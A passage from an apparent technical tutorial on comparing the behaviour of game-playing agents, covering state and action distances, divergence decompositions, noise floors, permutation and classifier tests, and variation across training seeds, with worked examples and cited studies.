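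The choice of states can change the answer completely. The differences between A and B in each area stay the same in this table, and only the set of states varies.

| States given to A and B | Average difference |
|---|---|
| From A's games | 0.24 |
| From B's games | 0.24 |
| From C's games | 0.36 |
| Equal numbers from each area | 0.25 |
| Base only | 0.60 |
| Left and right only | 0 |

Comparing the agents' actions in states from A's games gives the same result as in states from B's games only because the agents disagree in the centre and the base, which both visit equally often. The two results generally differ, so a report should include both.

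Sometimes there is a reason to compare two agents only in the states that one of them reaches. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) has language models watch a hidden program play a game and then write a program that imitates it. It compares the two programs only in states that the hidden program reaches. Otherwise, an imitator could score well by steering the game into positions where the right move is easy to guess.

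States that neither agent would reach are less useful for this comparison. An agent may act strangely in a position that its own play always avoids, and this would count as a difference even though it never affects a game. Agents that use memory are also harder to compare, because their actions depend on the earlier moves as well as the current state. A shadow agent sees the whole game, but another agent played it.

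### How different two actions are

So far, any two different actions have counted as equally different. This is reasonable for advancing and holding, but not for bets of 90 and 100 chips. Rahmani and colleagues define a separate distance between actions, from 0 to 1, for each of their five games.

| Game | What the agent chooses | Distance between two choices |
|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | One of four directions | 0 if the same, 1 if different |
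| Halite | Commands for many map cells | Share of cells with different commands |
| Poker | Fold, check, call or raise | 1 between folding and anything else, otherwise the difference in commitment |
| RobotRumble | Move or attack, and a direction, for each robot | 0.5 for a different direction, 1 for a different type of action, averaged over robots |
| RoboCode | Speed, three turning rates and firing power | Average difference, each as a share of its range |

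For BattleSnake, they rejected treating neighbouring directions as closer than opposite ones, because a turn to either side can be the best move or a fatal one. All-or-nothing distance is appropriate when no action can defensibly be called "almost right".

The poker distance uses a logarithmic scale:

commitment = log(1 + bet) / log(1 + stack)

With a stack of 1,000 chips, bets of 90 and 100 are 0.015 apart, while bets of 10 and 50 are 0.22 apart. Bets of 500 and 550 are only 0.014 apart, although they differ by more chips than bets of 10 and 50 do. Checking and calling both count as a bet of zero, since a player never has to choose between them. Folding and making a small bet are 1 apart, the maximum distance, as are checking and betting everything. A poker player might set these values differently, but any graded distance requires similar judgments.

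These are distances between single actions. For agents that choose actions at random, we can use these distances as the ground distance in a Wasserstein distance between action distributions. If one agent always bets 90 and another always bets 100, their total variation distance would be 1, but their Wasserstein distance would be 0.015.

Raw distances are not comparable across games. When Rahmani and colleagues drew five programs at random from their collection and kept the one closest to the hidden program, its average distance was 0.57 in Halite but 0.10 in RoboCode. RoboCode programs are not necessarily more alike in any important way, because the distance there averages the differences in five controls, and these may rarely be large relative to each control's range. The benchmark therefore reports the percentage by which the imitator's distance is smaller than a simple starter program's,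 which ranged from 34 to 72 per cent across the language models tested.

### Actions with the same effect

Some games have several actions that do the same thing. Suppose the running example has two buttons for holding, "hold" and "wait", and that A always uses "hold" while B always uses "wait". The agents play exactly as before, but comparing the buttons they press makes them look much more different.

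| Bin | Difference between buttons | Difference after merging "hold" and "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0 |
| Centre | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0 |
| Base | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average, weighted by visits | 0.59 | 0.24 |

We merge the actions by adding their probabilities before calculating the distance. This removes the spurious difference on the left and right and leaves the real differences in the centre and the base.

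In practice, different actions often have the same effect. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) examined eight games from ProcGen, a suite that generates its levels automatically and offers the same 15 actions in every game. Keshari sampled 400 states per game from random play and tried every action from a copy of each state. Two actions counted as equivalent if they led to the same images, rewards and game endings over that step and the next four. The 15 actions had only 4 distinct effects in Fruitbot, 5 in Miner and 11 in Starpilot, which had the most. Between 32 and 66 per cent of the entropy in the trained agents' choices came from choosing between actions with identical effects.

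Duplicate actions can also distort comparisons that use only an agent's most likely action. If an agent presses each of three identical "left" buttons 20 per cent of the time and "right" 40 per cent of the time, its most likely button is "right", although it goes left 60 per cent of the time. In Miner, merging equivalent actions before picking the most likely one changed the chosen effect on 38 per cent of steps. It is therefore better to merge equivalent actions and then compare the full distributions.

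Actions with the same effect can be merged state by state or once for the whole game. Moving left may have the same effect as standing still in a state where a wall blocks the way but not in the next state, so state-by-state merging usually combines more actions. It also requires software that can copy a state and try every action from it. Merging once per game is simpler and works on recordings, but it can combine actions that have the same effect only in the states tested. Keshari suspects that this happened in Starpilot, where agents choosing among merged actions scored 14.7 instead of 17.9. With six training runs, the drop could also be due to chance. His test states came from random play, and a trained agent may reach states where the merged actions have different effects. The states used to find equivalent actions should therefore include some from games played by the agents being compared.

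## When state and action comparisons disagree

For agents A and B, the total variation distance is 0.30 between the states they visit and 0.24 between their actions in the same bins, so they differ on both measures. For other agents, one distance can be large and the other almost zero. Both results can be correct, because some choices hardly affect where an agent goes next, while others affect the rest of the game.

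### Three grid worlds

Kanervisto and colleagues illustrate this with three cases on a 5-by-5 grid, where an agent earns more the sooner it reaches a goal. They measured the action distance between two policies by adding up the differences in action probabilities over every square that was not a wall, whether or not the agents visited it. For the state distance, they ran each policy for 10,000 games and added up the differences in each square's share of visits.

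In the first case, the researchers made the world increasingly random. The two policies still chose different directions, so the action distance stayed high. But the agents had less and less control over where they went, and both ended up wandering at random.

Suppose a game ignores the agent's choice with probability ε and makes a random move instead. The total variation distance between two agents' executed moves is then (1 − ε) times the distance between their chosen moves. Two agents that always choose opposite directions are 1 apart in their choices, but with ε = 0.9 they are only 0.1 apart in their executed moves. Kanervisto and colleagues call the action distance misleading here. That is fair if we care about what happens in this game, but the difference in choices would show up in a less random version.

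Choices can also have no effect in a game without randomness. Fu and colleagues give the example of a football player who stands idle far from the attack. If one version of the player presses random buttons and another presses none, the action distance between them is large even though the team plays the same way.

In the second case, two almost identical policies differ at a doorway: one goes through, and the other never reaches the far side except by chance. If all 25 squares were open, disagreeing completely in one square would add only 2 to an action distance that can reach 50, but the policies' visits would differ a lot.

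Fu and colleagues give exact figures for a similar case, comparing three equally short routes across a 5 by 5 grid, two near the diagonal and one along the edge.

| Pair of routes | Visited states where the choices differ | Wasserstein distance between visited squares |
|---|---|---|
| Two diagonal routes | 8 of 16 | 5.7 |
| One diagonal route and the edge route | 2 of 16 | 11.3 |

The policies in the second pair disagree only in the starting square, which counts twice because both routes visit it. The second pair is therefore four times as similar as the first by the action measure, but half as similar by the state measure.

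There is a limit to how far a small difference in actions can spread. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, proved a bound for discounted visitation distributions, which in terms of total variation distance is

TV(d_A, d_B) ≤ γ / (1 − γ) × (average TV between the agents' actions, weighted by A's visits)

The state distance can be at most 9 times the action distance when γ = 0.9, and at most 99 times when γ = 0.99. In a long game, agents that differ in 1 per cent of their choices could therefore visit almost entirely different states. The bound also implies that two agents that act identically in every state A visits will visit the same states equally often, provided the comparison uses full states and both agents play the same game against the same opponent. If a comparison finds different visits but no difference in actions, either binning has obscured a difference in the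 agents' choices or the agents did not face the same conditions.

The doorway mainly causes problems for averages. Kanervisto and colleagues also trained agents in a world with many doorway-like choices, where one direction earned a reward and the others either did nothing or restarted the game. They tried several ways of limiting how much the policy could change in each training update. Limiting the change in actions worked best on this task, but that limit applied to the largest difference in any single state, so one changed choice at a doorway counted in full. It therefore makes sense to report the largest difference in any well-visited bin alongside the average. For A and B, the largest difference is 0.6, in the base.

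In the third case, the two policies act identically in every square the agents can reach but differently in squares they can't. The agents behave alike, yet the action distance can be high if an evaluator compares their actions on a fixed list of states that includes unreachable squares. Comparing recorded play in shared bins avoids this problem because both agents must have visited those bins.

### When only actions can differ

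Lin and colleagues point out that telling players apart by states alone is impractical in a bandit game. A bandit has only one state, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several levers and receives a random reward. If two levers give the same average reward, an agent that always pulls the first will do as well on average as an agent that always pulls the second. Both agents spend all their time in the only state, so the state distance is 0, but the action distance is 1.

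They note a similar difficulty when the rules bring every player back to the same states. Luck can also make states a poor indicator of style. In 2048, comparing samples by the share of visited boards they had in common identified the right player only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for Playstyle Distance. Two players may share few states because their styles differ, or because the dice or the opponents led them to different states. More games are needed to tell which.

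In other games, comparing states works better than comparing actions. Lin and colleagues tested a measure that averages features of the screens and ignores actions. It beat Playstyle Similarity on small samples in a racing game where the styles included driving on grass instead of the road, which is visible on the screen. It did little better than guessing on a monotonous track in TORCS, another racing game, where the driving styles differed in speed and steering noise.

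### Combining states and actions

We can include both kinds of difference by counting each bin and action together. The joint state-action distribution gives the share of all an agent's decisions that are in bin b and use action a:

d(b, a) = d(b) × π(a | b)

A and B both make 30 per cent of their decisions in the centre. A advances in 80 per cent of those and B in 40 per cent, so "centre, advance" has a share of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for A and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for B.

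The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two joint distributions splits exactly into a state part and an action part. The ratio of the two agents' shares is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

log₂ (d_A(b, a) / d_B(b, a)) = log₂ (d_A(b) / d_B(b)) + log₂ (π_A(a | b) / π_B(a | b))

Averaging both sides over A's decisions gives

KL(joint) = KL(d_A ‖ d_B) + Σ d_A(b) × KL(π_A(· | b) ‖ π_B(· | b))

*Dual-Force* (Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius, 2025), a paper on learning varied robot behaviours from recordings, proves this for states, and the same algebra works for bins.

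In the centre, the divergence between A's and B's actions is

0.8 × log₂ (0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 × log₂ (0.2 / 0.6) ≈ 0.483 bits

In the base it is 1.2 bits. We then weight these by A's shares of 0.3 and 0.2.

| Bin | State part | Action part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Centre | 0 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Right | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Base | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| All bins | 0.60 | 0.385 | 0.985 |

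The state part comes to 0.60 bits and the action part to about 0.385, for a total of about 0.985 bits per decision. The right has a negative entry because A goes there less often than B, but neither column can have a negative total. The state part is therefore never larger than the joint divergence, as *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) also proves. When a log contains only states, the state part gives a minimum for the whole difference.

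For A and B, 0.30 and 0.24 add up to the joint total variation distance of 0.54 only because no area has both kinds of difference. Total variation distance does not generally split into a sum like this.

### What the split depends on

The split depends on which agent comes first, because the action part weights each state by how often the first agent visits it. From B to A, the state part is still 0.60 bits, but the action part is 0.405, for a total of 1.005. Rahmani and colleagues liken choosing whose states to use in an action comparison to choosing between these two directions.

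The two directions can differ far more than this. If A always advanced in the centre, the divergence from A to B would be 1.24 bits, but the divergence from B to A would be infinite, because B sometimes holds there and A never would. The divergence from A to B is finite only if, in every bin A visited, B used every action that A used there. This is stricter than requiring them to share all the bins, and recordings will rarely meet it when the bins are fine or there are many actions.

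Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem and also splits exactly into a state part and an action part. For A and B, states contribute 0.139 bits and actions 0.093, for a total of 0.232. The action part is the sum of the divergences between the agents' actions in each area, weighted by how often they visit it. The centre contributes 0.3 × 0.125 and the base 0.2 × 0.278. These weights work because A visits each of these areas as often as B does. If one agent visited an area more, its actions would need more weight in the average action distribution for that area.

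The choice of bins can move a difference from one part to the other. In the earlier example, where the left side is either clear or blocked, two agents with the same policy seemed to act differently because the first found the way clear 50 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. If they play only on the left, the divergence from the first to the second splits as follows.

| Bins | State part | Action part | Total |
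|---|---|---|---|
| One bin for the left | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Separate bins for clear and blocked | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

The two-bin split is better because it matches the agents' policies, but we could not have known that from the first row alone.

Adding actions to a state measure can also make it worse. Fu and colleagues did this with a measure used to reward new football strategies during training. With eleven players to control, the average number of distinct strategies among four policies fell from 3.3 to 2.3 in a counter-attack and from 2.7 to 1.0 in a corner kick. With three players, it stayed at 3.0. The researchers attribute the drop to misleading variety from the actions of many players. Reporting the state and action parts separately is therefore better than reporting only their sum, as with the two factors of Playstyle Similarity.

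### One choice can cause the whole difference

The state part and the action part describe where the difference shows up, but not what caused it. Suppose two agents each make ten decisions per game. They start in the base, choose a side of the map with their first decision and stay on that side for the other nine. The first agent goes left in 80 per cent of games and the second in 20 per cent, but after that they play identically.

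The state part is 0.72 × log₂ 4 + 0.18 × log₂ ¼ = 1.08 bits. The action part is 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12 bits, because the agents disagree in one decision out of ten. The state part is therefore 90 per cent of the total, although the first choice caused the entire difference.

Comparing whole games shows this more clearly. When we divide A's probability for a trajectory by B's, the starting position and the game's responses cancel because they are the same for both agents. Only the choices are left, so the divergence between whole trajectories is

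KL(trajectories) = average over A's games of Σₜ KL(π_A(· | sₜ) ‖ π_B(· | sₜ))

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves this formula, which has no separate state part. For the two agents that choose a side, it gives 1.2 bits per game, all from the first decision. For A and B, it would give 10 × 0.385 = 3.85 bits per game if both choose based only on the area they are in.

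The state part is still worth reporting, because someone defending the left side of the map needs to know that A goes there four times as often as B, whichever earlier decision causes the difference.

### Reading the two results together

In this table, "high" means clearly above what two samples of the same agent's play would give.

| State difference | Action difference | What it suggests | What to check next |
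|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The agents play alike at this level of detail, or the bins are too coarse. | Finer bins, and the order in which the agents visit them |
| Low | High | The agents choose differently in the same places, but the choices hardly affect where they go. | Actions with the same effect, how often the game overrides a choice, and whether the game has only a few states |
| High | Low | A few choices send the agents different ways, or the agents faced different conditions. | The largest difference in any one bin, the earliest point where the games diverge, and the opponents, seats and starting positions |
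| High | High | The agents go to different places and also act differently in the places they share, or the bins merge different situations. | The same comparison with finer bins, and a breakdown by bin |
| High | Unknown | The agents share too few bins to compare their actions. | More games, coarser bins, or running both agents on the same states |

A and B belong in the row with two high values. In the breakdown by bin, their visit frequencies differ only for the left and right, and their actions differ only in the centre and the base.

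## Separating a real difference from chance

If agent A played another 1,000 games against the same opponent, it would probably not make exactly 40 per cent of its decisions on the left again. The share might be 40.6 per cent, with 9.7 per cent on the right. Total variation distance adds up the sizes of these small differences and ignores their direction, so they can't cancel out, and two samples of A's own play will almost always have a distance above zero. A measure's noise floor is the average distance it gives between two samples of the same agent's play. A distance between two agents is evidence of a difference only if it is clearly above this floor.

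### How high the noise floor is

Take two samples with n independent decisions each, and a bin with a true share of p. The difference between the two measured shares has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p) / n), and its average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times that. Adding up the bins and halving the total gives

noise floor ≈ Σ √(p(1 − p) / (πn))

For K equally visited bins, this is about √(K / (πn)). The table shows the floor for 10,000 decisions per sample.

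| Bins | Noise floor |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 0.91 |

The approximation works only when the bins are well filled. It would give 0.56 and an impossible 1.78 for the last two rows, so those rows use an exact calculation.

The distance of 0.30 between A and B is about 30 times the floor for four areas. With 1,000 equally visited bins, the same distance would be much weaker evidence, because chance could account for more than half of it. With 10,000 such bins, two samples of one agent would usually be more than 0.30 apart.

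Social scientists have the same problem when they measure segregation. Their dissimilarity index, which compares how two groups are spread over schools or workplaces, has the same formula as total variation distance. *More Reliable Inference for the Dissimilarity Index of Segregation* (Allen, Burgess and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 20 people, two of them from a minority, are assigned at random to four units. The index averages 0.56, even though only chance separates the groups. To compare the speech of political parties in the US Congress, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) needed to measure how differently two groups choose among many options. Their paper, *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, reports a severe bias of this kind in the standard measures.

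More data lowers the noise floor slowly. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) shows that the worst-case error of the simple estimate shrinks in proportion to √(K / n), where K is the number of bins and n is the number of decisions, so it needs far more decisions than bins. The paper's estimator does roughly as well with n decisions as the simple one does with n × ln n. With 10,000 decisions, it roughly matches the simple estimate with 92,000. Using fewer bins also reduces the error and is usually easier.

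Unequal samples can also make one agent look more distant than another. In *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025) warn about comparing distances when one is estimated less precisely than the other. With 1,000 bins, the floor rises from 0.18 to about 0.41 if one of the two agents has 1,000 decisions instead of 10,000. An evaluator who wants to know whether B or C is closer to A should therefore use the same number of games for B and C.

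Chance also produces some action distance between two samples of the same agent's play. If the agent advances half the time, the samples will differ by 0.38 on average in a bin with two decisions per sample, by 0.18 with ten and by 0.06 with a hundred. A minimum count of two therefore still lets in a lot of noise. For A and B, whose bins hold at least 1,000 decisions per agent, chance would produce a distance of about 0.013, far below the measured 0.24.

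### Decisions from the same game

These figures assume independent decisions, but A's 10,000 decisions come from 1,000 games. If an agent that starts a game on the left tends to stay there, its ten decisions carry little more information than one. In the extreme case, where every game stays in one area, the effective sample size is 1,000. The floor for the four areas then rises from 0.01 to 0.03, and the floor for 1,000 bins from 0.18 to 0.52.

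We rarely know how strong this dependence is, so it is better to measure the floor than to calculate it. The simplest way is to split A's games at random into two halves, keeping each game whole, and compute the distance between the halves. We repeat this with, say, 100 random splits and average the distances. We do the same for B, since one agent may play more erratically than the other.

Each half has only 500 games, so the floor is higher than for the full samples. With well-filled bins it is √2 times as high, which for the four areas means 0.013 instead of 0.009 if decisions are independent. For a fair comparison, we should compare this floor with the distance between half of A's games and half of B's.

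A distance can be stable across repeated samples even if it is no larger than chance would produce. Kanervisto and colleagues checked the stability of their measures by dividing the standard deviation of each distance over repeated samples by its average, which doesn't show how much of the distance is due to chance. With 10,000 equally visited bins and no real difference, the distance would be close to 0.52 every time. Their larger samples also had many episodes in common, so the distances would vary less than they would with fresh recordings.

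### Shuffling the agents' labels

A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as the measured one.

1. Compute the distance between A's games and B's games.
2. Pool all 2,000 games and shuffle the agent labels, so that 1,000 random games count as A's and the rest as B's. All decisions from a game keep the same label.
3. Compute the distance again.
4. Repeat the shuffle 9,999 times.
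5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the measured one) / 10,000.

If the agents play alike, the labels are arbitrary and the real distance should look like the shuffled ones. For A and B, the shuffled distances would average between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on how strongly decisions within a game are related. None would come near the real distance of 0.30, so p would be 0.0001, the smallest value that 9,999 shuffles can give.

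Shuffling single decisions would be a serious mistake. If every game stayed in one area, two samples of A's own play would typically be 0.03 apart, but shuffled decisions would be only about 0.01 apart, so the test would find a difference between A and itself most of the time.

The shuffle also has to match how the games were recorded. If the agents played against several opponents or from several seats, we should shuffle labels only among games with the same opponent and seat. If they played the same random seeds, each seed gives a pair of games, and we should toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its labels. To measure the noise floor in that case, we need to record each agent a second time on the same seeds, with fresh random numbers for the agent's own choices. Splitting one recording in half would put different seeds in each half and bring back the luck that pairing was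 meant to remove.

Testing the actions alone needs a further change. A made 4,000 decisions on the left and B made 1,000, but after a shuffle of whole games each label would have about 2,500. The more even split makes the estimates more precise, so the shuffled differences on the left would be about 20 per cent too small. We can largely avoid this by shuffling the labels separately for each bin, among only the games that visited it, and keeping the number of those games that belong to each agent fixed.

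### The interval and the excess over the floor

We can use a bootstrap to estimate a range for the size of the difference, which a p-value doesn't show. We draw 1,000 of A's games at random with replacement, do the same for B, and compute the distance. Repeating this many times shows how much the distance would vary between recordings. For A and B, a 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.31 if decisions were independent, and from about 0.27 to 0.33 if every game stayed in one area. With paired seeds, we draw pairs of games instead of single games.

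The excess over the floor, here 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29, is also worth reporting. It tends to understate the true distance because chance inflates a large distance less than a small one. When A's true share of a bin is well above B's, sampling errors in either direction mostly cancel out, so chance raises the average distance only in bins where the shares are nearly equal. If the shares in the running example were the true ones, these bins would be the centre and the base, and they would add about 0.005 to the average measured distance, half the floor. Apart from sampling error, the true distance therefore lies between the excess and the measured distance.

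Allen and colleagues simulated this with 50 units of about 30 people each and a 20 per cent minority. They also tested a bootstrap correction, which doubles the measured index and subtracts the average index across the resamples.

| True index | Average error | Average error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 0.225 | 0.054 | 0.005 |
| 0.634 | 0.012 | −0.001 |

The correction works well when there is a real difference but leaves more than half of the error when there is no difference. The recommended approach is therefore to test for any difference first and stop if the test finds none.

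Intervals and tests based on a bell curve can also be badly wrong. In another of their simulations, with a true index of 0.292, a standard test should have rejected the true value 5 per cent of the time but did so 18.6 per cent of the time. Using the bootstrap to set the threshold reduced that rate to 6.9 per cent.

### Training a classifier instead

Training a classifier is a way to test for a difference without choosing bins or a distance. If the classifier can learn to tell which agent played a game it has not seen, the agents must differ. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label the two samples, shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set. They then train the classifier on the training set and measure its accuracy on the test set.

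If two agents play the same way, a classifier trained to tell their games apart has an average accuracy of 0.5 on n test games, with a standard deviation of √(1/(4n)). With 1,000 games for training and 1,000 for testing, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6 per cent is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55 per cent, the test has about a 94 per cent chance of detecting the difference with 1,000 test games and about a 26 per cent chance with 100.

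The formula assumes independent examples, so each example has to be a whole game. If decisions from one game end up in both the training and test sets, the classifier can memorise that game's distinctive positions and their label. It would then beat chance even if both samples came from the same agent. With paired seeds, both games of a pair should go into the same set, and a test that shuffles the labels within each pair should replace the formula.

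Whole games also carry more information than single decisions, whose areas identify the agent at most 65 per cent of the time. Suppose we guess A if more of a game's decisions fall on the left than on the right, guess B if fewer do, and toss a coin for ties. If decisions within a game were independent, this rule would identify the agent in 92 per cent of games. If all the decisions in each game fell in the same area, the nine after the first would add no information, and the limit would still be 65 per cent.

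Classifier tests can be sensitive even with modest samples. A small neural network trained by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, using 201 test images, detected the difference between positive and negative facial expressions in 99.7 per cent of repetitions. When both samples contained a mixture of positive and negative expressions, it wrongly detected a difference in 0.2 per cent of repetitions.

The main drawback is that the training games can't also be used as test games. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes such tests as unsuitable for small samples for this reason, and adds that they lose power by scoring each example only as right or wrong. The loss is not always serious. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) shows that when samples come from two bell-shaped distributions that can differ only in their averages, the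 power of a simple classifier test improves with more data at the best possible rate.

Accuracy near 50 per cent may only mean that the classifier was too weak or had too few games to learn from. High accuracy can come from something trivial, such as a time stamp or a difference in how the log records the same action. It therefore helps to check which games the classifier labels most confidently and which features it relies on, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest.

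### Testing many bins or measures

After finding an overall difference, an evaluator will want to know which bins it comes from. For A and B, this takes eight tests, one for the share of decisions and one for the rate of advancing in each of the four areas. If the agents were identical and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 per cent level would be 34 per cent (1 − 0.95⁸). With 1,000 bins, about 50 would look significant by chance.

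The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 8 ≈ 0.006 here. For 1,000 bins the threshold is 0.00005, and a permutation test needs at least 19,999 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. A less wasteful method divides each bin's difference by its standard deviation, so that noisy bins don't dominate, and records the largest result from each shuffle. A bin counts as different if its real difference, scaled the same way, exceeds 95 per cent of these maximums. This method accounts for the relationship between bins, since a decision made on the left is one that was not made elsewhere.

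If a few false alarms are acceptable, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits their expected share among the reported bins. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × rank / m. That result and all those before it count as real. For example, if four of the eight p-values were 0.0001, the next was 0.03 and the rest were large, Bonferroni would keep four results. Benjamini-Hochberg would keep five, because 0.03 is below 0.05 × 5 / 8 ≈ 0.031.

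Trying several distance measures or bin sizes creates the same problem. The evaluator should choose one main measure in advance and either correct the other results for multiple comparisons or present them as exploratory.

### Two agents or two training methods

If agents A and B were trained with different methods, a difference in their behavior may have nothing to do with the methods, because two runs of the same method can also produce agents that behave differently.

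An experiment from 2025 shows how large this variation can be. The researchers trained five agents in each of eight Atari games with PPO, changing only the random seed. They recorded 30 episodes per agent, took 5,000 screens from each recording and sorted the screens of all five agents into shared clusters. They computed the total variation distance between every pair of agents. The chance figures in the first row of this table come from the formula above, which assumes independent screens and equally visited clusters.

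| Agents | 50 clusters | 200 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from chance | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Freeway, all pairs | 0.05 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| Enduro, all pairs | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| Q*bert, first and third | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Q*bert, first and second | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The Freeway agents are no further apart than two samples of one agent would be, and their distances double when the number of clusters quadruples, as the formula predicts for pure noise. Enduro is harder to judge because related screens from the same episode could raise the distance expected from chance. In Q*bert, three of the five agents tied for the highest score. The first and third of these visited nearly the same screens, but the first and second had few screens in common. An evaluator who compared the first two without knowing their origin might easily have attributed the difference to different training methods.

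The researchers also trained new agents from identical starting weights in four of the games. In Boxing and Q*bert, these agents still diverged, so chance in early play was enough to cause the difference.

In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) ran each training method ten times on each of 18 simulated control tasks and recorded 20 episodes per trained policy. For every pair of runs, they computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policies' actions, averaged over both directions, in states that the ten runs had visited. The two baseline methods earned high returns, but runs of the same method differed greatly. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one policy began with a small hop, another walked, and a third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

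QED is a method for making separate training runs more alike. It trains two estimates of the value of each action and makes the policy more random wherever the estimates differ, since separate runs would probably differ there too. This cut the average divergence between runs about a hundredfold. A well-chosen setting did not reduce returns, but the strongest settings reduced them by about 5 per cent with one baseline and by more than 10 per cent with the other. The variance of returns fell by up to half with the first baseline and did not improve with the second.

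Making two policies more random lowers the divergence between them, even if their average actions stay the same. If two bell-shaped policies have averages 1 apart, their divergence is 50 when both standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5 when both are 1. Hussing and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the policies' actions over 100 steps, and this fell considerably too. Some of the hundredfold reduction in divergence may still come from the added randomness. The researchers measured each method in the states its own runs reached, so the figures for two methods describe different sets of states.

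To test whether two methods produce different behaviour, we need several runs of each, and we have to treat each run as one observation. We compute the distance between every pair of runs, then subtract the average distance between runs of the same method from the average distance between runs of different methods. If two runs of A's method are typically 0.28 apart, a distance of 0.30 between A and B is little evidence that the methods differ. For the permutation test, we shuffle the method labels over whole runs. With three runs per method, there are only ten ways to divide the runs into two equal groups, so p cannot be lower than 0.1, however many games each agent plays. The minimum is 1/35, or about 0.03, with four runs per method and 1/126, or about 0.008, with five.

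The report should also include the average distances within each method, because two methods can produce the same typical behaviour but differ in how consistently they produce it.

### Real but trivial differences

With enough games, a permutation test will detect differences too small to matter. For example, a slightly altered copy of A might make 40.5 per cent of its decisions on the left and 9.5 per cent on the right. Its distance from A would be 0.005, which the test would rarely detect with 1,000 games per agent because the noise floor is about 0.01. With a million games each, the floor falls to about 0.0003 if decisions are independent, and the test would detect the difference almost every time.

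The remedy, as with win rates, is to choose the smallest difference of interest, δ, in advance and test whether the distance is below it. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) uses this kind of test to judge whether a classifier's predicted probabilities are close enough to the true ones. For two agents, a simple version compares δ with the bootstrap interval for the distance, after correcting for the upward bias in estimates of small distances. If the whole interval is above δ, the difference is large enough to be of interest. If the whole interval is below δ, the difference is too small to be of interest, even if p is 0.0001. If the interval includes δ, the evaluator needs more games to decide.

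With δ = 0.05, A and B clearly differ, since even the wider interval starts at about 0.27. The altered copy of A would count as the same agent for this purpose. A margin of 0.05 means ignoring any difference that could be removed by moving 5 per cent of an agent's decisions to other areas. The margin must be set for a particular measure and set of bins, because splitting bins can increase the true distance between two agents but never reduce it.

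## Explaining a difference and testing whether it matters

The joint total variation distance of 0.54 between agents A and B measures how much they differ, but not how. To find out how they differ, we can rank the bins by how much they contribute to the distance, watch games from the top bins, describe the behaviour and test that description on new games. We can then change the game to test whether the difference has consequences.

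### From a distance to a description

Total variation distance is a sum over bins, so each bin makes its own contribution. For the joint state-action distribution, bin b contributes

½ × Σₐ |d_A(b, a) − d_B(b, a)|

| Bin | Contribution | Share of total | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.15 | 28% | A is there four times as often |
| Right | 0.15 | 28% | B is there four times as often |
| Centre | 0.12 | 22% | A advances twice as often |
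| Base | 0.12 | 22% | B advances four times as often |

This table has only four bins, so it can almost serve as the description. A plays on the left and B on the right, and they have opposite habits in the centre and the base. A description that mentioned only the lanes would leave out 0.24 of the 0.54.

With thousands of bins, some will rank near the top by luck, so it makes sense to rank only those that passed a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons. It also makes sense to merge neighbouring bins that differ in the same direction, so that there is less to watch.

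Cherep and colleagues warn that looking through a few trajectories is unreliable and prone to confirmation bias. Two simple precautions are to draw clips at random from each agent's visits to the top bins and to hide which agent is playing.

Suppose a viewer concludes that A stays in the base to defend it. The counts show only that A holds there 80 per cent of the time. If A is defending, it should hold more often when enemy pieces are nearby. We can check this in new games, since the viewer based the description on the old ones. If enemies are nearby half the time, the results could look like either row of this table.

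| Explanation | A advances, enemy near | A advances, no enemy near |
|---|---|---|
| A defends the base | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| A rarely leaves the base | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both rows average 0.20, the figure in the original log. Only the first supports the word "defend".

### Checking measures against human judgment

The identification task shows whether a measure can recognise an agent, but not whether it captures what people mean by playing differently. Osborn, Samuel and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Evaluating Play Trace (Dis)similarity Metrics*, using the judgments of a designer of Prom Week. In that game, the player influences the social lives of high-school students by choosing who does what to whom, such as having Chloe flirt with Doug.

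For each of 25 sets of games, the designer rated how much five games differed in strategy from a reference game, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and calculated the typical error of several measures. One was Gamalyzer, a version of edit distance that accounts for the order of moves. The researchers tried it with two ways of describing a move.

| Measure | Typical error |
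|---|---|
| Gamalyzer, moves with different social aims never match | 0.208 |
| Counts of social aim, initiator and target | 0.219 |
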